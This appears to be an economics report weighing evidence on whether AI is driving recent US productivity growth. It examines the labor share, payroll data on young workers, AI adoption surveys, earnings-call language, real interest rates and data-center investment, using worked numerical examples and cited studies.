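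Newer models have made several of Acemoglu's assumptions outdated. The 27 percent saving came from experiments with early chatbots that helped people with single tasks, such as writing a document or answering a customer. AI agents can now finish software tasks that would take a person about a week. When an agent does a whole task unaided, the labor saving is closer to 100 percent, minus the time people spend instructing it and checking its work. The 23 percent came from research on computer vision, which is a poor guide to the cost of using a language model. He also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research, which Carollo and colleagues think it already appears to be doing.

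The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Share of tasks affected | Total cost saving | Rise in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| 33% | 30% | 10% |

Only the last row reaches a full percentage point a year. The formula is accurate only for fairly small changes, so it is poorly suited to forecasting a transformation. It's more useful for checking what would have to be true for AI to explain the recent rise in productivity growth.

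A calculation based only on growing use is also too low if better models increase the gains of existing users, as may be happening now. Suppose the average gain rose from 20 to 30 percent while the share of hours rose from 4.1 to 5.7 percent. The total contribution would rise from 0.82 to 1.71 percent, adding 0.9 points in that period.

But firms also bear the cost of fitting AI into their own systems, and Soto and colleagues note that nobody can observe this cost directly. Executives may also overestimate the gain. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American firms in which measured productivity gains lagged behind the ones executives perceived.

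### Is productivity accelerating elsewhere?

If AI is the cause, productivity should also be rising in other rich countries that use it. In the winter of 2025–2026, research teams put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Across the four countries, 69 percent of businesses reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

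British productivity has recently been growing about as fast as American productivity. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor 2026) reports that British output per hour rose 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. It grew 1.3 percent a year from 2009 to 2019, so growth has sped up by about as much as in the United States. This counts against explanations that apply only to the United States, such as its immigration policy or the size of its data-center boom.

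The comparison with Britain does little to distinguish the effect of AI from that of labor hoarding, because the pandemic disrupted employment there too. A single year's growth is also weak evidence of a new trend. And Britain's statisticians have only just changed their method, after finding that the old survey increasingly overstated hours. The change raised estimated growth for 2009–2019 from 0.7 to 1.3 percent a year, an increase half as large as the acceleration. Adding Germany and Australia would make the comparison more useful, particularly if growth were higher where firms use AI more intensively.

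### What would settle the dispute

The two explanations imply different outcomes once firms start hiring normally again. If hoarding is the cause, productivity growth should drop back toward 1.5 percent once the surplus workers are gone. If AI is the cause, productivity growth should stay high while hours recover, and output should accelerate as it did in the late 1990s. But confirming a one-point difference in national productivity growth takes at least seven years.

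Industry data could give an answer sooner. If AI explains the rise, productivity should have accelerated more in industries where people use AI for more of their working hours, compared with each industry's own past trend. This link should remain after allowing for earlier hoarding, and it should hold in industries that don't sell AI. The effect should also be a plausible size. If AI is involved in 10 percent of an industry's hours and makes those hours 30 percent more productive, it should have raised the industry's productivity by about 3 percent in total. An effect many times larger, as in the results for 2022 and 2023, suggests another cause.

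Records from individual firms would be even more decisive. A statistical agency could match firms' spending on AI with their payrolls and sales. It could then compare firms that gained access to a new AI system at different times for reasons unrelated to their performance, such as a supplier's staggered release. Sales matter as much as payrolls here, because Baslandze and colleagues find that firms seem to gain mainly through innovation and higher demand, not cost cutting. Suppose firms using AI produce 40 percent of national output, and the comparison shows that AI raises their productivity growth by 2.5 percentage points a year. AI would then add 1 point to national growth, enough to explain the pickup. If AI raises growth at those firms by only half a point, it adds 0.2 points nationally, and most of the rise since 2022 must have another cause.

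## Whether the falling labor share is a sign of AI

American workers received 52.7 percent of what nonfarm businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947. Most economists would expect the share to fall if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. But it has been falling for about 25 years, and economists were arguing over the causes long before people used chatbots at work.

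### Why AI could lower the share, or hold it up

Automation lowers the labor share most directly by moving tasks from people to machines. For example, if an insurer's work consists of ten tasks that each earn a tenth of its income, and people do six of them while machines do four, workers receive 60 percent of the income. If AI then takes over one of the six and each task still earns a tenth, the labor share falls to 50 percent.

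New tasks for people raise the labor share, as in a well-known model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. If the insurer now needs people to review the AI's decisions, and this task is as valuable as each of the others, people do six of the eleven tasks and the labor share recovers to 55 percent.

The share can also change with no further automation, simply because the economy accumulates capital. As in Nordhaus's model, extra capital lowers workers' share if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, is above one, and raises it if σ is below one. The standard formula is:

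*capital's income ÷ labor's income = constant × (capital ÷ labor)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)*

Starting from a labor share of 60 percent, this gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share if capital per worker doubles | If it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 57% | 49% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% |

Economists long assumed that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was exactly one because the labor share had been so stable. Karabarbounis (2023) notes in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that a stable share also fits other elasticities if technology only makes labor more productive. AI could change the elasticity, since a system that can do most of what an office worker does is a much closer substitute for that worker than older office equipment is.

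Work that only people can do may keep the labor share high even after a lot of automation. Suppose a home inspection costs $100: $40 for equipment, $30 for an inspector's visit and $30 for someone to write the report. Workers get 60 percent. If AI then writes the report for $20, the workers' share drops to a third ($30 of $90). If the prices of the equipment and the AI later fall by three-quarters, the visit still costs $30 but the whole inspection costs only $45, so the workers' share rises to 67 percent. The share fell when AI took over a task and rose when AI and equipment got cheaper, so neither change alone shows how much of the work AI is doing.

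### A decline that began before AI

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the official labor share peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960. It stayed around 63 percent for much of the late twentieth century, fell sharply from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The latest decline began after the pandemic. So workers have lost roughly ten points since the late twentieth century, six to nine of them by the 2010s.

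The labor share has also fallen outside the United States. Karabarbounis estimates a worldwide fall of roughly 6 percentage points since 1980, with declines in most countries of Europe and Asia.

Several economists conclude that AI can't be the main explanation for the falling labor share. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the labor share's record low to a decade of ordinary automation, cost cutting and capital spending (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found only small and somewhat mixed effects of AI on the labor market.

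Most of the long decline in the labor share happened too early for AI to have caused it, but AI may have added to it recently. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, accepts that the share was already falling and expects AI to speed up the fall. He argues that data centers use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, so investing in them instead of factories or housing lowers the demand for labor. If 5 percent of the economy's output moved from industries where workers receive 60 percent of the income to ones where they receive 10 percent, the national labor share would drop by 2.5 percentage points.

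There was little sign of such a shift up to 2024. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) divides the economy into fourteen sectors and separates changes within sectors from movements of output between them. Changes within sectors account for the entire decline in payroll's share of output between 2019 and 2024. The same was true of the declines in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012, so this pattern can't distinguish AI from whatever caused the earlier declines. The data end before much of the data-center boom that worries Krugman.

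The New York Fed researchers also compare the years since the pandemic with earlier business cycles. Before 2000, the labor share typically rose in a recession, fell in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. Its path since 2019 seems to them to match the first two stages of that pattern, and they see little evidence of a new phenomenon.

The article came out in June, before the Bureau of Labor Statistics published data for the two latest quarters. If the old pattern holds, the labor share should eventually recover as the expansion continues, but it didn't recover meaningfully in the expansions of the 2000s and 2010s.

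### Too many explanations

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) lists technology, globalization, the market power of large firms, weaker unions and changes in the workforce as explanations for the older decline, and finds that the literature as a whole explains it "many times over". For example, if separate studies attribute 60 percent of the fall to technology, 50 percent to imports and 70 percent to market power, some of those estimates must overlap or be wrong.

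Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible causes of the decline are technological, though he says this isn't necessarily the dominant view. His frequent coauthor Brent Neiman gives a good reason to think so. Labor shares fell in countries with strong unions, such as Germany, as well as in countries without them. The declines were generally largest where the price of computing and communications equipment had fallen fastest, as one would expect if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one.

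On the other side, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) that policy decisions held back most workers' pay by weakening their bargaining power, and that technology played little part. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since employers who can replace staff with software can more easily refuse them raises.

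This confusion has already misled forecasters. In *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains*, Garga, Olivei and Wang (2024) took the labor share's stability in the 2010s as a sign that some causes of its decline might have largely ended, but two years later the share was at a record low.

### The Boston Fed's comparison of industries

The most direct study of the recent decline is *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, 2026), by two of the same Boston Fed economists. It tracks individual industries, such as hospitals and food manufacturing, each year from 2019 to 2025. The labor share fell in many of them, so the decline isn't due to a single unusual industry.

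Garga and Olivei assess two possible causes of the falling labor share, technological change and rising market power. They find that technology played some role in the decline across industries, while the evidence that market power rose on its own is more limited.

It's hard to tell from the labor share alone whether firms have raised prices or adopted new technology. Suppose a bakery sells $100 of bread an hour and pays $60 in wages, ignoring the cost of flour. If it raises its prices 10 percent and loses no customers, the labor share falls from 60 percent to 54.5 percent. If it instead buys an oven that lets the same staff bake 10 percent more bread, and sells the extra at the old price, the share falls by the same amount. Only the oven raises output per hour, so it helps to check whether productivity rose in the same industries where the labor share fell.

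Technology can also create market power. Horwich (2026), in *Welfare gains from technology substantially reduced by tech-driven rise in market power*, describes research finding that the gains from new technology in the American economy since 1980 went increasingly to a few leading firms. Their markups (how far price exceeds cost) rose sharply, and the expense of the technology kept new competitors out. Garga and Olivei say this could be happening now, and if so, technology and market power are not entirely separate explanations for the falling labor share.

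This result is better evidence for an effect of technology in general than for an effect of AI. The study period begins almost four years before ChatGPT was released, and an industry's labor share could fall because of warehouse robots or ordinary software. Attributing the decline to AI would require evidence that the industries that use it most had the largest declines relative to their own earlier trends. Comparable tests of productivity have given conflicting results.

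Grossman and Oberfield warn of another problem with comparing industries, which is that AI can also change the labor share in industries that don't adopt it. Suppose AI lowers the labor share from 60 to 55 percent in the half of the economy that adopts it, and from 60 to 58 percent in the other half by weakening workers' bargaining position there. The national share falls by 3.5 points. But a researcher who uses the second half as a baseline would see a gap of only 3 points in half of the economy, and would attribute just 1.5 points of the national decline to AI. If workers in the second half gained instead, the researcher would overstate the decline caused by AI.

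### What counts as workers' income

The official labor share is one of several measures, and they give very different numbers. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of all domestic income. By that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

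Much of the difficulty in measuring the labor share comes from the self-employed. An Uber driver earns money both for driving and for supplying a car, but tax records show only the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay for their work as employees, which can imply that their capital earns a negative amount. If the self-employed earn $10 billion in total, but their hours would be worth $12 billion at employees' pay, the method implies that their cars, shops and tools earned minus $2 billion. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that their income is split between labor and capital in the same proportion as income in the rest of the economy.

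Depreciation is the loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. Gross output includes the money needed to replace that equipment, and net output leaves it out. Karabarbounis reproduces the national accounts for 2019, which give these labor shares:

| Definition | Labor share in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of GDP | 53% |
| Same, leaving out self-employed people's income and taxes on production (less subsidies) | 62% |
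| Same, also leaving out depreciation | 76% |

Leaving out the income of the self-employed has the same effect as dividing it in the proportion that Karabarbounis prefers.

The choice between gross and net matters more as firms switch to assets that lose value quickly, such as computers and software. A firm that produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages and loses $10 to depreciation has a labor share of 60 percent of gross output and 67 percent of net output. If it switches to computers, and depreciation rises to $16 while wages fall to $56, the gross share falls to 56 percent but the net share stays at 67 percent. The official series uses gross output, so an AI boom could lower it partly because firms have to keep replacing their chips. Karabarbounis still favors gross output for studying production, since replacing equipment uses real resources and statisticians can only estimate depreciation.

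Taxes also distort the figures. A doctor who owns her practice might take $400,000 as salary, or $150,000 as salary and the rest as profit if that lowers her tax bill. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share since 2000 to business owners relabeling their pay as profit. Using corporate data avoids the problem of the self-employed but doesn't correct for this relabeling.

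The new international rules for national accounts could have a similar effect. When statisticians start counting firms' own data as investment, recorded output will rise but wages won't, so the measured labor share will fall unless they also revise the earlier years.

Garga and Olivei find that the recent decline in the labor share appears under different definitions. The uncertainty is mainly about its size, so any fixed threshold (such as "below half") is a poor trigger for policy.

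### The share partly repeats the productivity figure

Because the labor share equals hourly pay divided by the value of output per hour, small changes in it follow a simple rule:

*growth in labor share = growth in hourly pay − growth in output prices − growth in labor productivity*

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.2 percent and productivity 2.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If output prices rose about 3.5 percent, as consumer prices did, the labor share must have fallen by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage points. With the same growth in pay and productivity but 2 percent inflation, it would have fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. Higher inflation can therefore lower the labor share much as automation would.

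Rising oil prices seem to have lowered the labor share in the spring of 2026. As of early August, the Bureau's figure was 53.7 percent for the first quarter and 52.8 percent for the second. Yet unit labor costs (hourly pay divided by output per hour) rose in the second quarter. The labor share can fall while unit labor costs rise only if output prices rise even faster, or if revisions to the data account for the difference. Roytburg attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. When the oil price jumps, American producers immediately earn more per barrel, while their workers' pay barely changes.

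Productivity mattered more in the third quarter, when it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and hourly pay grew at 2.8 percent. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits heavy investment in equipment and research. He also says people have been staying longer in their jobs and getting better at them.

Revisions to productivity also change the labor share. The 8 December revision raised third-quarter output per hour by 0.3 percent. If price estimates didn't change, this alone lowered the labor share by almost 0.2 points. On the same day, the Bureau cut its estimate of second-quarter pay growth, which lowered the third-quarter share by roughly another 0.1 points. The share would have been about 53.0 percent on the November data, so the reported new record low depended on the revisions.

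The first quarter's figure changed even more. In May, Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported it as 54.1 percent, 0.4 points higher than the figure published in August. By comparison, the New York Fed researchers put the whole decline since before the pandemic at 1.6 points.

Rising productivity and a falling labor share therefore should not count as two separate pieces of evidence for AI. If statisticians overestimate output by 1 percent, measured productivity will be 1 percent too high and the measured labor share about half a percentage point too low.

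### How often it would raise a false alarm

Record lows in the labor share have been a bad warning sign of AI. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001. Once it had left that range, each further decline set a new record. A warning based on record lows would therefore have been triggered repeatedly in the 2000s, before generative AI existed.

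Another record low in the labor share should count as only weak evidence of transformative AI. Suppose the share would reach a new low in nine years out of ten if AI were transforming the economy, and in five out of ten if it weren't. Someone who gave transformation a 10 percent chance beforehand should then raise that to only about 17 percent after seeing a record low. The capital-share reading in Stanford's tracker has the same weakness, because it rates the continuation of an old trend as strong evidence.

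The speed of the decline could be more informative. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labor share falls by nearly 4 points a year, fast enough to cross the whole 54-to-57 percent range of the 2010s in about ten months. The actual share fell from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7 percent in the third, a little over half that pace. This is striking, but it covers only two quarters, and judging by the arithmetic, prices and revisions probably explain much of it. If the share kept falling at this rate through 2027 while inflation was low, they would no longer explain the decline.

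AI's effects could also be hard to see in the labor share, because AI could raise the official share in the early years of adoption. Under the J-curve, firms pay people to reorganize work, but the accounts don't count what those people create as output. Suppose a firm with $100 of output and $60 of wages moves a twentieth of its staff to reorganizing work. Its recorded output drops to $95 while its wages stay the same, so its labor share rises from 60 to 63 percent.

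The labor share is more useful for showing who gains from faster productivity growth. If output per hour and hourly pay, adjusted for output prices, both rose 10 percent in a year, the labor share would stay at 52.7 percent. If pay rose only 2 percent, the share would fall to about 49 percent, and a government would have good reason to think about how people who live on wages would benefit from AI. But the government would learn this no sooner than it learned about the productivity growth, because the Bureau publishes both figures in the same release.

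## Whether jobs data, adoption surveys and interest rates move earlier

Several kinds of data from outside the AI companies might give an earlier warning than productivity figures. Employers may stop hiring before their output per hour rises. Firms have to start using AI before they can gain from it, and someone has to build the data centers before that. Investors could react earliest, since they trade on what they expect.

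### Payroll records of young workers

A company that expects to need fewer people can stop hiring immediately, without dismissing anyone or waiting for its sales to change. Workers in their early twenties would be affected first. Their work may also be easier for AI to do, because much of what they know comes from textbooks and written procedures, the kind of text language models are trained on. Experienced staff have more knowledge that nobody has written down.

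In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for this pattern in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could automate each occupation's tasks. They compare employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

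Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations ended up with 89 young workers for every 100 they started with, 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. This shortfall has grown from 15 percent in the data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

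The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. These workers didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than others, and base pay hardly differed between the groups. The decline was steepest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

A shortfall of this kind is far too small to see in total employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in its payroll sample in November 2022. About 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs come to less than 1 percent of the total (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21). Employment in the whole sample rose about 6 percent over the same period.

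The records aren't much quicker than the official statistics, though. The lab updates its dashboard every month, but the paper's results for June came out on 12 August, about the same time as the first productivity figure for the second quarter. Any real lead has to come from firms cutting recruitment before AI raises their output.

### Did interest rates cause the gap?

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet call the rise in interest rates the most plausible cause. Job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve began raising rates at that time, and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Almost half of the decline among software engineers and customer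 service workers, two occupations featured in the first version of "Canaries", had happened by June 2023. It was only in August 2023 that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies.

They also explain how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups gain as many people from the age band below as they lose to the one above. If hiring slowed most in the exposed occupations, for whatever reason, young workers there would show the largest decline.

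Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. In the August paper, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity doesn't change this result.

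That control is weaker than it appears. The sensitivity estimates predate 2020, rely mainly on goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish workers by age, so they could easily miss how the 2022 rate rises affected young programmers' job prospects. A better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly concede the point about timing. When they control for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. Even this result is now less solid, because the estimates with firm controls proved sensitive to improvements they made in the August revision to how they match and clean the records.

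### Overhiring, education and the measure of exposure

Other critics blamed overhiring by technology companies, as Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations did rise about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, which was over by November 2022, and overhiring doesn't readily explain the other 17. The result barely changes without computer occupations and shrinks only slightly without technology firms.

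Five alternative measures of AI exposure give similar results, with young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falling by 10 to 13 percent. But the measures probably agree partly because they all give high scores to office work, so they can't show whether AI or something else about office work caused the decline.

Education is the hardest of these problems. College graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, and controlling for the share of graduates halves the estimated gap, from 18 points to 9. The payroll data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, the control removes part of the real effect and 18 is closer, but 9 is closer if graduate employment has weakened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

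ADP's sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both sources, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample contains few very small firms and the main analysis leaves out new ones, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs elsewhere.

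All this is compatible with Luck's finding that AI exposure didn't predict which industries' growth in hours slowed, because he compared whole industries. Workers in their early twenties are too small a group to change an industry's total hours by much.

The payroll gap has produced one warning so far, and nobody can yet say whether it was correct. A transformation couldn't stay confined to people under 26, so the signs to watch for are the gap spreading to older workers and firms dismissing people as well as not hiring them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees faint signs of a similar pattern up to age 34.

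### How many firms use AI

Firms can't gain from AI until they use it, so adoption should rise before productivity does. The quickest source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses in rotation and produces new figures every two weeks. Workers answer questions about generative AI every quarter in the Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey, and the Atlanta Fed asked senior executives about AI in November 2025.

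Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the three, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) adds a version of the Census figure that gives larger employers more weight:

| Survey | What it measures | Result, around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use any AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 32% |
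| Household survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Much of the spread comes from what the surveys count. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 1,000. If the large firm and ten of the small ones use AI, 11 percent of firms are users, but they employ 55 percent of all workers. If half of the workers at those firms use AI themselves, 28 percent of all workers are users.

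Weighting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Census Bureau's weighted figure is still less than half of the Atlanta Fed's. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may think only of substantial uses, and that executives may know more about what their firms do. Executives may also feel pressure to say that they use AI.

Rewording a survey question can cause a false alarm. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, and reported use in manufacturing more than doubled.

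Since then the figure has risen slowly. It stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, reporting on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, puts it at just over 21 percent for the whole second quarter. Six months earlier, slightly over 20 percent of firms had expected to be using AI by then. Firms' plans therefore seem to predict adoption fairly well about half a year ahead, although in 2023 firms expected adoption to grow considerably faster than it did.

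### Having AI and relying on it

A firm counts as an AI user whether a manager occasionally uses a chatbot to shorten an email or AI agents handle most of its customer service. In Allen's comparison, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. Of the executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey, 35 percent used AI for no more than an hour a week, and another 29 percent used it for one to five hours.

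*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes AI adoption as "widespread but shallow" and finds that it consists mostly of subscriptions. Baslandze and colleagues add in a later summary that most firms with AI rent it from a provider and invest little of their own capital.

This makes the adoption rate a poor early warning of the change that matters most here. If every firm that now uses AI to draft emails gave a third of its work to AI agents, the economy would change enormously, but the share of firms using AI would stay the same. Daily use or hours of use would be better measures, and AI spending per employee would probably be better still. But much of the information on prices is private, as Soto and colleagues point out. A price rise could also look like heavier use, and a more capable model may finish the same job with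 less computing.

### What executives say they have gained

Executives might notice productivity gains before those gains appear in their companies' accounts. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 executives for the May 2026 version of the study. The main wave ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025 and drew 603 responses, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). On average, executives reported that AI had raised labor productivity, and they expected further gains. But they reported larger gains than the researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue.

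Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is that revenue takes time to arrive. If a design studio's employees finish their projects in 10 percent less time, the owner notices at once, but revenue per employee stays the same until the studio finds more clients. If this delay is typical, executives would report gains before the official figures show them, perhaps by a year or more.

Other explanations are less encouraging. The owner may be overestimating the gain, or the employees may be taking longer breaks. Competition could also drive down the price of design work, so that the studio does more and earns the same. Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, similarly argues that whatever AI makes abundant will probably become less valuable (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*). In that case, output measured with a good price index would still rise, but revenue wouldn't.

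Following the same firms for two years could test whether reported gains show up in revenue after a delay. If the firms that reported the biggest gains in 2025 go on to have the fastest growth in revenue per employee, the survey works as a leading indicator. Without that evidence, it is hard to tell whether the reports reflect real gains or optimism.

Such optimism is very common in earnings calls, where executives of listed companies explain their quarterly results to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to classify what executives said about productivity in about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 firms, covering 2000 to 2025. The share of sentences about productivity that mentioned AI rose from 1.5 percent in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6 percent three years later, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity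 on earnings calls*.

About 95 percent of executives' sentences about AI and productivity concerned future gains. This partly reflects how executives talk, since 74 percent of their other sentences about productivity also looked ahead. If the remaining 5 percent of the AI sentences describe present or past gains, they made up about 0.8 percent of all talk about productivity at the end of 2025. Realized gains from other sources made up roughly 22 percent (0.26 × 84.4).

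The more useful signal is whether executives move from promising gains to reporting them. The share of their statements that concern future gains has held steady since 2023, so this shift has not yet appeared. Lichtenberg reports that firms which speak positively about AI have also raised their investment and research spending. This spending backs up their statements, but the statements still show what they hope for rather than what they have achieved.

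### What real interest rates would show

Investors can respond to AI before any firm adopts it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. Expecting AI to kill everyone has the same effect, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. They derive both results from standard theory.

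The usual formula, for a case with no risk of catastrophe, is:

*real interest rate = impatience + curvature × expected growth in consumption*

Impatience is how much less people care about next year than about this one. Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they consume more. When curvature is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

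With impatience of 1 percent and curvature of 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 1 + 2 = 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. With curvature of 2, the rates would be 5 and 21 percent. A yearly risk of extinction works much like extra impatience, so if people thought there was a 3 percent chance of extinction each year, the 3 percent rate would rise to about 6 percent.

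These are large differences, but they assume that investors are certain. Suppose investors think growth might stay at 2 percent for five years and then jump to 10 percent for the next five. If they were sure of the jump, the ten-year real rate would be 7 percent, the average of 3 percent for the first five years and 11 percent for the next five. If they gave the jump a one-in-five chance, the rate would be only about 3.7 percent, compared with 3 percent if they expected no jump. At even odds it would be about 4.8 percent. Investors could therefore take transformative AI quite seriously and still raise the rate by less than a point, which many other things can also do.

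When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They suggested that either the market was right and transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Real interest rates have since become less reassuring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July tracker bases its mild reading for these rates on the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds. Investors who shared the AI Futures Project's November forecasts and expected explosive growth to follow quickly should demand a far higher rate than usual.

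### Why interest rates are hard to interpret

A high real rate has several possible causes. Governments that borrow more have to offer investors a better return. Central banks raise rates to fight inflation, as the Federal Reserve did in 2022 and 2023. Companies that borrow to build data centers also push rates up, even if the data centers turn out to be useless. Researchers can partly separate these causes by looking at how bond yields move in the days around a major AI release, when little else has changed. A slow shift in opinion wouldn't show up that way.

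A low interest rate is ambiguous too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Its effect on rates depends partly on who expects to benefit. An accountant who thinks AI will take her job in five years has good reason to save more now, however rich the economy becomes. Someone who expects AI to produce expensive treatments for aging might also save to pay for them, and both kinds of saving would push rates down.

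Investors may also fail to foresee transformative AI. Even those with the strongest views have weak incentives to correct bond prices. A trader who thinks long-term rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may lose money for years before it pays off. If the trader expects a catastrophe, the bet is worthless unless rates rise early enough for the trader to spend the profit first.

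Interest rates are therefore most useful as a check on other evidence. A rise of several percentage points in long-term real rates, with no surge in government borrowing and no tightening by central banks, would be worth taking very seriously. Rates at ordinary levels mainly show that investors as a group aren't betting heavily on an imminent transformation, and investors might be wrong.

### Data centers, chips and electricity

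Companies build data centers for customers they expect in the coming years, so construction should rise well before any effect on productivity. Soto and colleagues treat the Census Bureau's monthly figures on data-center construction as a leading indicator of expected demand for computing. But the buildings account for only a minor part of a data center's value, because most of the money goes into the equipment inside.

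The national accounts record purchases of computers and related equipment every quarter, but don't separate AI servers from office laptops. One way to estimate AI spending is to extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute any excess to AI. If the old trend would have led to $100 billion of spending and firms actually spent $250 billion, this method attributes $150 billion to AI. The estimate becomes less reliable every year, because nobody knows how many laptops firms would have bought without the AI boom. The big cloud companies also report their capital spending each quarter, but their figures include investment unrelated to AI and leave out the value of data centers they lease.

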